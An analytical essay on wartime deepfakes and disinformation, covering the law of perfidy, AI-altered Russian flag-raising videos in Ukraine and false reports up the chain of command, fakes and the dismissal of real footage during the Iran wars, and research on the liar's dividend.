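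Some deepfakes would clearly count as perfidy. If an army posted a fake video of its own soldiers surrendering so that the enemy would hold fire, and those soldiers then attacked, it would have feigned surrender just as if they had waved a white flag. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) raises the same concern about synthetic footage of medics. It also proposes that commanders, who have a legal duty to verify targets, should be at least 95 percent sure that footage is authentic before using it to justify a strike in a populated area, and at least 85 percent sure in an uninhabited one.

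Fake orders are harder to classify. In *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, Akkuş (2025) argues that a deepfaked commander who sends troops to a compromised position, where the enemy kills or captures them, would meet the criteria for perfidy. But those troops acted because they trusted their commander, not because they thought the law protected them from attack. Akkuş also considers a hypothetical army that lures 500 enemy soldiers into an ambush by broadcasting that a village has few men left. Akkuş concludes that the army could probably defend this as a ruse, because the soldiers did not enter the village believing that the law protected them. By the same reasoning, a fake order to advance is a ruse, and military manuals have long treated false radio messages as lawful.

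A fake order to surrender falls between these cases, because soldiers who lay down their arms expect legal protection as prisoners. It can be called perfidy on the grounds that the deceiver used this expectation to capture them. If the captors treat them properly, however, the soldiers receive the protection they expected, so arguably nobody has betrayed their confidence. The argument for perfidy is much stronger if the captors planned from the start to shoot the soldiers as they came out, and killing people who have surrendered is a war crime in any case.

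A violation of Article 37 also requires that the perfidy lead to someone's death, injury or capture, so a video that nobody obeys is not enough. The narrower statute of the International Criminal Court makes treacherous killing and wounding a crime but does not mention capture. If the Zelensky deepfake had persuaded a platoon to surrender and the captors had treated the men well, the court's prosecutors would still have struggled to charge the video's makers with perfidy.

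## Fabricated battlefield gains in Ukraine and commanders misled by their own side

Since 2025, Russian military units and bloggers have published many videos of soldiers raising the Russian flag in Ukrainian towns and villages that Russia did not control. The videos reach the public, foreign governments and the analysts who map the front. Some units may also have made them to deceive their own generals. Generals are easier to deceive than the soldiers who ignored fake surrender orders, because they depend on reports from subordinates and usually hope to hear that an attack has succeeded.

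### From real flags to generated soldiers

In summer 2025 Russian forces began relying on infiltration, in which a few soldiers slip past Ukrainian positions without establishing lasting ones of their own. Some of these soldiers unfurled flags where a drone could film them, and Russian officials then presented the footage as proof that a settlement had fallen. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 10, 2026* (2026) describes how edited montages from many places replaced short single clips that winter.

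Raising a flag this way could cost the soldiers their lives. Brigadier General Alexander Bakulin, who commands Ukraine's 19th Army Corps, said in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had struck a group of Russians soon after a video showed them with flags. Filming elsewhere avoided that risk. Vladyslav Voloshyn, a spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces, said in January that one Russian unit's command was sending its headquarters videos of supposed advances that it had filmed far from the front, RBC-Ukraine reported. A unit could therefore deceive its superiors with video without using AI, as long as nobody checked the location.

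An editor can use an AI video generator to stage a flag-raising safely and still show the right place, by adding a soldier with a flag to drone footage of a real frontline village. Viewers can match the houses and roads to a satellite image, although the soldier was never there. Bern found that Russian sources also mix altered scenes with authentic flag-raisings in one montage, which makes the altered scenes easier to believe. Other edits join a close-up of a man waving a flag to a wide view of the settlement, as if both were filmed in the same place.

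The institute's publications give different dates for when this began. Its 10 May assessment already mentioned AI-made flag videos, many of them released just before Russia's Victory Day on 9 May. Bern's later study for the institute dates the first AI-altered flag video to 11 June. The May clips may not have met that study's standard, but by June Russian sources were posting such videos in large numbers.

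Russian soldiers still carried real flags into settlements. Sources in the Ukrainian command told BBC News Ukraine in September that infiltration was still the main tactic, according to The New Voice of Ukraine. They said Russian troops turned to AI when they could not get even a small group into a settlement, which let them claim places their soldiers could not reach.

### The videos of summer 2026

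Bern counted at least 35 videos that appeared to be AI-altered between 1 June and 30 August 2026: 8 in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software flagged at least 10 of them as altered with high confidence. The evidence for the others is mainly faults that analysts could see. This evidence isn't necessarily weaker, because the software sometimes missed alterations that were obvious to a trained viewer.

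Some of the faults were obvious. On 27 July a blogger called Divgen posted footage of a soldier with a flag outside Bilyi Kolodyaz, in the Kharkiv region. The soldier was far too tall and then vanished. In an August clip from Mykolaipillya, in the Donetsk region, a flag melted into a roof. Editors panned, zoomed and cut away quickly to give viewers less time to notice such faults.

The software traced the altered footage to two commercial video generators, Sora from the American company OpenAI and Seedance from the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI closed Sora's website and app in April and reportedly planned to end developers' access on 24 September, but the fakes continued. In *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*, Katola (2026) describes an AI-altered clip of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka that a blogger posted on 15 November. Losing one generator made little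 visible difference because editors could use others.

At least 10 Russian regiments and brigades appeared in the videos, although appearing in one does not prove that a unit made it. Eight were fighting around the "Fortress Belt", a line of fortified cities in the Donetsk region that is the Kremlin's main objective. The Russian defence ministry, the state news agency TASS and official unit channels on Telegram all published suspect footage of these units. The 3rd Combined Arms Army's channel posted at least two of the videos.

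The 36th Motorised Rifle Brigade had an obvious reason to welcome such help. A blogger called Voin DV credited it with taking seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. In March, the Ukrainian military observer Kostyantyn Mashovets had reported that the brigade's parent army had investigated it and found it had exaggerated earlier gains.

Russian sources used the same technique to hide losses. On 12 August, President Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had retaken 26 settlements around Oleksandrivka. Two days later, a Russian source posted footage that supposedly showed Russian soldiers still holding several of them. The detection software flagged scenes from six settlements as altered.

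### How the videos exploit front-line maps

To map the front line, open-source investigators first locate a clip by matching its buildings, roads and tree lines to satellite images. They then infer from the action who is there. If a drone has filmed Russian soldiers walking through a village, for example, Russian forces have at least reached it.

The soldiers with real flags exploited the difference between reaching a village and holding it. Because of this difference, the Institute for the Study of War records infiltrations separately from advances. It has still made mistakes, including one that did not require AI. In May 2026 it accepted that Russian troops had only infiltrated an area near Novoandriivka, in the Zaporizhzhia region, that it had earlier assessed as seized.

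If an editor inserted the soldier into a video of a village, the video no longer supports the inference that Russians were there. The location still checks out because the village is real, and some bloggers supplied maps and reference points to help people confirm it. But the background would match just as well with or without a real soldier, so the match can feel like confirmation while providing almost no evidence that the soldier was there (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Bern advises analysts to look more closely at the soldiers and flags instead of checking the location again.

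Footage is more useful when it undercuts the claims of the side that filmed it. Footage published on 28 April showed Russian forces shelling eastern Kostyantynivka, a city in the Fortress Belt. The institute concluded that Russia probably had no troops there, contrary to Russian claims. An army rarely shells ground that its own soldiers occupy, and a unit that wants credit for taking a district has no reason to fake evidence that it failed to take it. In Robert Jervis's terms, such footage is closer to an index than to a signal.

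Bern gives no example of an altered clip that led the institute to move its front line. The more certain harm is that analysts must spend extra time on each video and may now discount footage of real advances. Bern also warns that Russian sources may turn to AI-altered satellite images, since an AI tool in Google Earth has let users fabricate pictures of military sites. That would be more serious, because investigators use satellite images to check other evidence.

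### Kostyantynivka and the call to Trump

Russia's claims about Kostyantynivka had some basis. In its assessment of 15 June, the Institute for the Study of War (2026) agreed that Ukraine's position in the city was deteriorating. But Bakulin estimated that only 93 to 153 Russian soldiers had entered the city. The institute suspected that flag videos published that day from the city's western and southwestern edges were AI-generated.

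On 3 July Putin held a staged meeting with several commanders and greatly exaggerated Russian advances in Kostyantynivka. That day and the next, Russian sources posted at least four suspect videos of soldiers waving flags in the city. On 4 July Putin spoke to President Trump by phone. According to Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov, Putin emphasised the capture of Kostyantynivka and said that Ukraine's European partners had a false idea of the front.

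Bern concludes that the Kremlin used the claimed capture to influence the American government. This is a reasonable reading of the call, and Ukrainian officials had made the same accusation before. In December 2025 the head of Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation said, according to RBC-Ukraine, that Russia had no strategic victories "but lies to Americans that it does".

It is much less clear whether the videos contributed anything. There is no public evidence that Trump saw them, believed the claim or changed a decision because of it. Putin could already speak to Trump directly and did not need a video to make the claim. The videos may have played a supporting role, much as the dummy landing craft did in Operation Fortitude, by making the claim look established to anyone who searched for it.

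American intelligence does not seem to have accepted the Russian account. In August the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, went to Moscow and urged Russia to make a deal before its military and economic situation worsened, according to The Irish Times' *CIA director gives bleak assessment of Russia’s war in Ukraine* (2026). This is weaker evidence about Trump, who could have given Putin's word more weight than the CIA's.

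### False reports inside the Russian army

Bakulin said in June that Russian commanders had already told their superiors that Kostyantynivka had fallen and were now attacking to make the report true. Voloshyn described the same thing near Hulyaipole, in the south. He said Russian troops there had orders to take Vozdvyzhivka, Ternuvate and other villages by mid-June, although their command's maps already showed the villages as captured. Both men spoke on the record, but they belong to the opposing army, and outsiders cannot inspect the Russian maps.

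In November 2026 the *Financial Times* published a similar account from the Russian side. An unnamed person familiar with Putin's thinking said that a colonel boasts to a general about capturing a settlement, and the news then goes to the General Staff and finally to Putin. McHardy (2026), in *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories*, quotes the person as saying, "By the time they're done reporting they've already retreated." The troops are then ordered to take another settlement as if they still held the first. The source blamed this for many of the losses on both sides and said that Stalin used to shoot people for it.

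The quotations include no unit, date or place, so nobody can check them against a particular attack. They match what the Ukrainian officers had said five months earlier, which makes the general pattern fairly credible. But the source was describing exaggerated reports, which officers can write without AI. Some outlets went further and ran headlines saying that generals were showing Putin AI-made victories.

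Dobropillia, a town in the Donetsk region, is the best example of that stronger claim. In October, commanders told Putin they had captured it, and he announced its fall. The defence ministry released drone footage of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building. Partway through, the flag suddenly seems to hang from its opposite edge. Ruslan Leviev, who heads the open-source group Conflict Intelligence Team, said neither compression nor a camera fault could explain this. Nearly three weeks after Putin's announcement, Ukrainian forces still held their lines in the town, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026).

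Anyone who watches the ministry's footage can see the fault. It is not publicly known whether a general showed it to Putin or believed it himself. Журавльов (2026), in *FT*, cites Sviatohirsk as another sign that Putin relies on false reports. Andriy Biletsky, a Ukrainian corps commander, went to the town to disprove an AI fake of its capture.

Putin's own figures were far too high. In September he said that Russian forces had taken 6,500 square kilometres since the start of the year. Open-source analysts put the gain at 1,500 at most, according to УНН's *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War calculated a gain of only 119 square kilometres from January to October, after subtracting what Ukraine had retaken. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but even the higher estimate is less than a quarter of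 Putin's figure.

This proves that Putin's statement was wrong, but it doesn't show whether he was repeating what his generals had told him or deliberately misleading his audience. The Institute for the Study of War's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 16, 2026* (2026) left a similar question open about the top commanders, judging that they were either unaware of the real situation or unwilling to admit it. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, had claimed advances near Kupyansk well beyond those claimed by even the most optimistic nationalist bloggers. Someone on his staff had very likely noticed the discrepancy.

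Several other sources think Putin is misled. Unnamed Western officials told the *Financial Times* in December 2025 that the army and security services were sending him embellished reports, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian generals painting 'winning war' for Putin*. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Former top officials say Putin being misled about progress of war* (2026) cites two unnamed former Kremlin officials who described him as increasingly deluded about the war.

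Ratcliffe expressed the same view on the record in December 2026, saying that Putin "was getting rosier assessments" of the war (Lister, 2026, *Putin misled about battlefield situation, says CIA director*). As CIA director, he could draw on secret intelligence. But he had also been pressing Russia to settle, and telling a leader that his generals are lying to him is one way to do that. It is unclear how directly he told Putin. *CIA director says he traveled to Moscow to give Putin clearer picture* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that he met Putin in person, whereas The Irish Times reports that Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB security service, received his message.

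The most direct evidence that an officer used AI to deceive his superiors is also among the weakest. On 5 December, the military analyst Rob Lee said the Russian command had recently removed a regiment commander near Dobropillia for passing off AI-altered videos as proof of advances. Lee did not name the commander, the Institute for the Study of War could not verify the report, and no Russian official had commented, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Commander Reportedly Fired After AI-Faked Battlefield “Victories”*.

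A similar report came in July, when a source that covers Russia's northern forces claimed that their commander, Yevgeny Nikiforov, had dismissed the head of the 127th Motorised Rifle Regiment and one of his battalion commanders over the video of the giant soldier at Bilyi Kolodyaz. Yet about a week after that video appeared, the defence ministry announced that Russian forces had captured the village, while Ukraine's General Staff placed them 10 kilometres away. If the dismissals happened, the army may have punished the officers for embarrassing it, since the ministry made the same false claim.

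### A false victory in 1944

False reports can lead an army to disaster even without forged pictures. In October 1944 Japanese naval airmen attacked an American fleet off Formosa, now Taiwan, and Japan's high command announced that they had sunk 11 aircraft carriers, when in fact they had sunk none. Many of the pilots were inexperienced and took crashing aircraft and distant fires for burning ships, so the first reports were probably honest mistakes.

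The Japanese navy soon learned from reconnaissance that American carriers were still operating, but it didn't tell the army. Army leaders believed the American fleet was crippled, so they abandoned their plan to fight the main battle on the island of Luzon. They sent tens of thousands of men to Leyte instead, where most of them died.

As in the Russian accounts, the news was too welcome for people to question, and those who acted on it relied on others to check it. Historians can trace the Japanese decision from the false report to the troop movements, but nobody has publicly done this for a Russian attack in 2026, whether or not it involved an AI video.

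### Orders from Moscow or units covering for themselves

In May, the Institute for the Study of War thought the videos' growing sophistication pointed to a Kremlin-coordinated campaign. Its view had changed by September, when Bern considered the production of AI-altered footage a grassroots effort by several bloggers and some units, though one that served a deliberate Russian campaign to make victory look inevitable. Daniel Mealie, who leads the institute's geospatial team, also called it grassroots.

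The timing of the videos does little to show whether they were centrally directed. They clustered before Victory Day and around the call to Trump, which is consistent with central direction. But the Kremlin also sets its commanders deadlines, and a unit about to miss one has its own reason to fake a success, so a rush of videos before important dates would be likely either way.

The faults in the videos fit local production better than a campaign run by a ministry, which would probably not have approved a video showing a soldier several times too tall. Only some units appear in the videos, and at least one already had a reputation for false reports. The reported dismissals, if true, also suggest local production, as does the mockery from pro-war Russian bloggers, who call the practice "neural flag-sticking".

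The defence ministry and TASS, however, gave the videos official exposure, and central bodies may also have produced fakes. After Putin's press conference on 27 November 2025, a blogger with ties to the Kremlin accused state media of inventing territorial gains and using AI to create videos of Ukrainians surrendering, according to Ukrinform's *ISW rejects Russian claims that 'frontline in Ukraine will imminently collapse'*.

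The most likely explanation is that units and friendly bloggers make most of the flag videos and Moscow promotes the ones it finds useful, which would not require an order. Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, told the *Financial Times* that the Kremlin faces no pressure at home to correct its claims. An officer who fakes a capture can therefore expect his superiors to welcome it, at least until it embarrasses them. A leaked instruction, or the same template in videos from unrelated units, would be good evidence that Moscow exerts tighter control.

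### How the predictions fare

The campaign fits the prediction that successful fakes will match what the target already hopes is true. The Kremlin wanted advances by certain dates, and the videos appeared to show them. But the campaign is limited support for the prediction, because the public evidence shows that superiors accepted false reports but doesn't show that a video persuaded a superior who would otherwise have doubted one.

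The prediction that fakes alone will rarely mislead commanders with their own sensors also survives, since no counterexample is publicly known. But it was based on the assumption that a commander's sources are independent of the deceiver, and in this case the unit making the false claim may also fly the drones and write the reports. A Russian colonel can then control most of what his general learns about a village, much as the British did with German intelligence in 1944. He can also tell from the general's next order whether the story worked. The general could still check by sending a drone from another unit.

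The Kostyantynivka videos seem to fit the prediction that fakes work best alongside real events, because they appeared during real fighting in the city. They don't confirm it without evidence that they influenced anyone's decision. RFE/RL's *'Not AI': Ukraine Fights To Debunk Russia's Battlefield Claims* reports an early sign of the predicted harm to genuine footage near Kupyansk, where Russians dismissed a Ukrainian officer's video of himself as AI-generated.

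It is harder to apply the prediction that investigators will identify a fake's maker only after the fake has had its effect. Many of the videos credited a regiment or brigade by name, so viewers knew at once who stood to benefit, but not necessarily who had made the videos. Anatoly Radov, a Russian blogger, suggested that the original Bilyi Kolodyaz footage came from a private chat that the unit's commander used, and that someone later altered it. If so, the officers who reportedly lost their posts may not have made the fake.

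## Mass fabrication and the dismissal of real footage

People who follow a war on their phones can rarely check anything for themselves, whereas a Russian general who doubts a flag video can send a drone to look at the village. During the wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026, people following on their phones had to judge an enormous amount of synthetic video. Some believed fakes, and others rejected genuine footage because they thought it looked like AI.

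### Two wars with Iran

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a 12-day war. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran together, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel, the Gulf states and American bases.

Forgers invented similar scenes in both wars. In 2025 they showed Tel Aviv in ruins, Ben Gurion airport destroyed and wrecked Israeli F-35 jets. In 2026 they added captured American soldiers, a burning aircraft carrier and Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire. A smaller number of fakes favored Iran's opponents. One from 2025 showed Iranians cheering "We love Israel!", and some from 2026 showed Iranian officials hiding in women's clothes.

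The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body, counts the articles its network of fact-checkers publishes each month. The table compares figures from two EDMO reports, *Israel-Iran war* (2025) for June 2025 and *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) for March 2026.

| Fact-checking articles | June 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | 1,502 | 1,690 |
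| About the war with Iran | 212 (14%) | 665 (39%) |
| Involving AI, on any topic | 147 (10%) | 338 (20%) |

The second war accounts for only part of these increases. It was still going on in late March, whereas the first ended after 12 days. The AI share had reached 20 percent in January 2026, before the war began, so forgers were already using AI more for other subjects. In April the war's share of fact-checks fell to 11 percent, according to EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026).

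Fakes drew very large view counts in both wars. BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* reported over 100 million views for the three most popular fakes of June 2025. In March 2026, BBC Verify estimated that AI-generated videos and satellite images of the new war had drawn hundreds of millions of views. These figures don't show how much the audience grew, because the first covers only three videos and the second covers many. A few clips, reposted many times, can account for many of the views. Thompson (2026), in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, identified just over 110 different fakes from the first two weeks of the new war, and the BBC found one video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts.

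### Old footage with new captions

Most of the false footage in June 2025 was real footage taken out of context. Researchers at the Israeli Internet Association analysed 592 fact-checks by 50 organisations and found that this was true of more than 70 percent of the false content, while about a fifth came from AI tools, The Jerusalem Post reported. One video of a supposed Iranian attack on Haifa's oil refineries showed a firefighting drill in China in 2015. *Ballistic Fakes*, a summary by Ring, one of the researchers, still calls AI the leading tool for producing and manipulating false content. Both claims can be true, because putting a new caption on an old video doesn't require manipulating it.

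Recycled footage is free and contains real explosions, but AI can show a specific event that no one has filmed, such as the destruction of a particular airport. EDMO suggested that a shortage of real pictures also helped the fakes spread in 2025, because Israel had asked people not to share images of places hit by missiles.

Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada, reports in *The First AI War* that it expected to see the usual old photographs when the bombing of Tehran began. It found none, because residents were posting so much graphic footage of their own. AI-generated videos appeared within a day, after Iran fired missiles at Israel.

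People went on recycling footage in 2026. The British charity Full Fact found that much of the misinformation was older footage, according to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*. *'Narrative war'* (Chopra, 2026) lists video game clips that people passed off as missile strikes. Professional editors fell for such material too. Major Israeli broadcasters showed old videos and AI-generated content during both wars and once presented flight simulator footage as the bombing of Iran, according to IWPR, which trains and supports journalists in conflict zones.

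### Who made and spread the fakes

Iranian state media published AI fakes in both wars but did not always make them. In June 2025 the *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper tied to the Iranian state, posted a video captioned "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh traced it to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly generates scenes of imaginary destruction. The newspaper left the video up even after Factnameh debunked it and X users attached a correction. Russian officials did much the same with flag videos, promoting whatever suited them.

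State television also broadcast a fake picture of a downed F-35, and officials repeated the claim that Iran had shot down several of these jets. On 10 July, more than two weeks after the war ended, state television withdrew the claim and blamed it on a "Zionist psychological operation".

In 2026 the *Tehran Times* shared a fabricated satellite image of heavy damage to an American naval base in Bahrain. Iran had in fact struck the base, and BBC Verify had confirmed videos of the attack. The forger had used a Google AI tool to alter a genuine satellite image from February 2025, and three parked vehicles were in exactly the same positions in both images.

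Iran also used covert accounts. The Clemson University Media Forensics Hub (2026) exposed at least 62 accounts affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards whose owners posed as people in places such as Texas, Chile and Scotland. They had spent months building up followers. When the war began, they "completely pivoted" to footage of Iranian strikes, the Clemson analyst Ella Murray told Euronews (2026). That footage may not have been fake. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2026) that the material Iran spreads covertly "is rarely wholly invented".

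Israel and its supporters also used AI. Early in the 2026 war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a 72-second video in which he urged Iranians, in Farsi, to overthrow their government. Netanyahu doesn't speak Farsi, and EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that Spanish fact-checkers found the voice was AI-generated, though the picture was real. In the earlier war, a covert network calling for regime change in Iran timed its posts to Israel's strike on Evin Prison, according to Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025).

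The Israeli Internet Association found that 90 percent of the AI-generated items from June 2025 served Iran's side, compared with 72 percent of all false content. An Israeli organisation made these judgements, and a video that serves Iran may come from someone with no connection to the country. But an imbalance is plausible, because Israel and the United States had plenty of genuine footage of successful strikes to publish, while Iran was losing the air war and had more reason to invent victories.

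Many of the people who posted fakes had no known link to any government. Mahsa Alimardani, who works on technology and human rights at Witness, told PolitiFact that it is hard to know whether the accounts using AI to spread the Iranian government's story belong to sincere sympathisers or contractors. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, had seen accounts in India and Pakistan that appeared to be posting for money.

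### Paid by the view

X pays some of its users according to how many people see their posts. To join the programme, a user needs a paid subscription and five million views in three months. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, estimated for BBC Verify that X pays about $8 to $12 for every million views by verified users.

At Graham's rates, someone who spends 40 cents on an eight-second clip recovers the money after 33,000 to 50,000 paid views. Ten million such views would bring in only $80 to $120, although Graham called viral AI content "basically a money printer" for creators in the programme. To earn much more, creators have to post large numbers of clips, and software can now do most of the generating and posting.

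In early March 2026, X announced that it would suspend creators from its payment programme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without a label. Its head of product said that 99 percent of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to "game monetization". X has an interest in this explanation, since it can deal with greedy creators more easily than with hostile states. It does not publish how many accounts are in the programme and did not answer the BBC's questions.

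The penalty gives paid creators a reason to label their fakes, but only if X catches those who don't. X relies on data embedded in the video file, which users can remove, and on user-written corrections, which rarely become public. An account that posts fakes for a government doesn't need the payments. The rule doesn't cover old footage with a false caption.

AFP's *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026) reported that the fakes were still circulating about a week later. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told AFP that creators did not seem deterred. He pointed to an AI clip of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike on Israel, posted by an account eligible for payment, which got more views than the message announcing the crackdown. His assessment was an impression from the feeds he monitors, and it came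 too early to show what effect the penalty might have over several months.

### What Community Notes can measure

The corrections on X come from Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading. A note appears on the post if enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. X releases the data on all notes, including those that never appear, so researchers can see what worried the volunteers.

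A Brookings search of this data for AI-related words found more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI-generated content in the first weeks of the 2026 war, the most since generative AI tools became widely available. Such notes had made up 7 to 8 percent of all notes for about two months, compared with 1.5 percent around the 2024 US election.

Brookings warned that a note mentioning AI doesn't prove that anyone used it. The count includes volunteers' notes that correctly identify a fake, notes that wrongly call a genuine video AI-generated, and notes explaining that a video is not AI. The search terms also included "bot" and the names of several chatbots, so the search could pick up a complaint about an automated account that had posted only text.

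The percentage also covers notes on every subject, not just Iran. It was already rising before the war, partly because of posts about a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and violence involving immigration officers in Minnesota. The fivefold increase since 2024 is good evidence that X's volunteers now mention AI far more often. To find out how much of the increase reflects fakes, researchers would have to draw a random sample of the posts and determine which ones were AI-generated.

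### Views, beliefs and decisions

A view count includes people who scrolled past a clip, laughed at it or watched it to see why others were calling it fake. Alexios Mantzarlis, founder of the publication Indicator, says in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that people who aren't much interested in a war take in a quick impression that stays at the back of their minds, whether or not the clip is realistic. If he is right, fakes may influence viewers who would recognise them on a second look. But his account is a hypothesis that can't be tested with view counts.

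The clearest reported effect on a senior decision-maker comes from President Trump, who said that videos of the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire led him to call his generals and ask whether they were real (Ward, *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media*). The generals told him that the ship was fine, and he announced online that nobody had even shot at it. This fits the prediction that fakes will rarely mislead commanders who have better sources, although Trump's own account is the only evidence for the call.

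The effect on support for the war is much less clear. Brookings thought Iran hoped to wear down American support by exaggerating the damage it had done, and saw early signs of division among Trump's supporters. But Trump had campaigned on ending "forever wars", so some of his supporters had reason to object to this one without seeing any fakes. Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation at Northwestern University in Qatar, suggested to Ward that the invented victories were also meant to make Gulf states press for de-escalation. There is no public evidence that a Gulf government changed its policy because of the fakes.

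Fakes may have mattered most to people under bombardment. In June 2025 Israel sent residents of Tehran evacuation warnings, some of them vague or inaccurate and some in the middle of the night. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that AI-generated alerts and spoofed official messages circulated at the same time. Residents could not easily tell which warnings were real, and an internet blackout made it harder to ask anyone. A family could have taken to the roads because of a false alert or dismissed a real one, but nobody has counted how many people did either.

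### The graves at Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war, a strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren, and early investigations found that American forces were probably responsible. A few days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves.

Some accounts run by Iranians abroad who oppose the government immediately called the photograph AI-generated, but investigators later confirmed that it was authentic. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that people had rejected images of the dead because of remarks such as "The lighting is too good", without any forensic test. X's chatbot, Grok, also wrongly told users that real pictures of the ruined school came from another country.

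Iranian officials made the denials easier. On the day of the strike, Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a child's bloodstained backpack. Alimardani told PolitiFact that the government had "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery" and helped people who denied that the bombing had happened. British propagandists did similar damage in the First World War by mixing invented atrocities with real ones.

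The embassy could have used genuine photographs of the school and the graves instead of the fake. Whoever chose the backpack image may have thought it more moving or believed it was real. Either way, it gave sceptics a sound reason to doubt the next picture from an Iranian official, but not to keep doubting the graves after independent investigators had confirmed the photograph.

Fakes have not changed how Human Rights Watch investigates possible war crimes, according to Sam Dubberley, who directs its technology and investigations division. But he told the Reuters Institute that they slow the work down and make people "question everything". Investigators who want their evidence to stand up in court must now show that an image was not generated or altered, as well as when and where it was taken.

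### Netanyahu's fingers and a walk near Kupyansk

In March 2026 a rumour spread that Netanyahu was dead. His office released a video of him on 13 March, but the quality was low, and some viewers thought they saw six fingers on one hand. AI image generators used to make that mistake often, so the viewers concluded that the Israeli government was hiding his death with a deepfake. Netanyahu then released several more videos to prove he was alive, but the speculation continued. EDMO listed the story among the four false claims that circulated most widely in the EU that month.

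Zelensky had faced the opposite problem in 2022, when he needed to show that a video of his surrender was fake. He posted a genuine video within minutes, and people believed it. Netanyahu could reach the public just as easily, but his evidence was also video, which people were now doubting. Another video does little to reassure someone who thinks the government can generate as many as it likes. A public appearance in front of foreign journalists would be better evidence, because the government would have to fool or recruit all of them.

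Netanyahu's account had also posted the AI-dubbed Farsi message less than two weeks earlier. It isn't clear whether the people who spread the rumour knew about that, and many of them would have welcomed his death anyway. But when a leader uses synthetic speech for convenience, it becomes a little more reasonable to ask whether his later videos are real.

In Ukraine the dispute was over territory. Russia claimed to have captured Kupyansk, in the northeast, and then a nearby town. RFE/RL reported near the start of the war's fifth year that a Ukrainian officer had posted videos of himself walking around the second town to disprove the claim, and that Russians had replied that the videos were AI-generated. This was months before Russian bloggers began posting AI-altered flag videos in large numbers. Dismissing the officer's videos took far less effort and risk than filming them in a frontline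 town.

His walk was still fairly good evidence about who held the town, because he would have been taking a serious risk if Russian troops controlled it. Calling the footage AI let Russians avoid explaining how a Ukrainian officer could walk through a place their army had supposedly captured.

### Politicians who cry fake

In 2024 the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno published *The Liar's Dividend*, a study of whether politicians gain by calling true stories fake. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real political scandal, then saw a hypothetical response from the politician. Some responses stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, while others rallied supporters by blaming the story on the politician's opponents.

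Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician, including among people from other parties, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. But they were effective only against written reports, and made little difference when participants had video evidence. The denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

The weak result for video suggests that people will not disbelieve what they have seen just because a politician tells them to. However, the experiments took place before anyone could generate realistic video from a text prompt, so participants had much more reason than viewers do now to think that video was hard to fake. The study also covered only scandals involving American politicians, where the person in the video is well known. A denial may work better against footage that shows no recognizable person, such as an explosion or a row of graves.

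A case from Sudan is consistent with the American experiments. In June 2023, someone leaked a recording in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and others spoke frankly about the 2018 revolution and other political leaders. In July, Ardol claimed on X that his enemies had made it with AI. Investigations found that the recording was authentic.

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examined how people responded to this denial and to an actual deepfake from March 2024, in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order attacks on civilians. The news presenter Jonny Gould had shared the deepfake on X as genuine. Mohamed collected about 100 of the most-liked comments on each post, labelled them by whether the writer trusted the post, then sorted the distrustful ones by the reasons they gave.

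Of the 105 comments on Ardol's post, 91 percent rejected his claim that the recording was AI-generated, and 2 percent accepted it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices, local slang and inside jokes. Others said they had known for years what he was like.

Commenters also rejected the deepfake of Burhan, but mostly for reasons other than recognizing it as fake. About 82 percent of the 106 comments expressed distrust of Gould's post, and 9 percent expressed trust. Among the reasons for distrust, 37 percent concerned Gould himself or his supposed motives, while only 10 percent mentioned AI or fabrication. Another 16 percent came from people who seemed to accept the fake recording as real but disagreed with what Gould said about it, including some who defended the order they thought they had heard.

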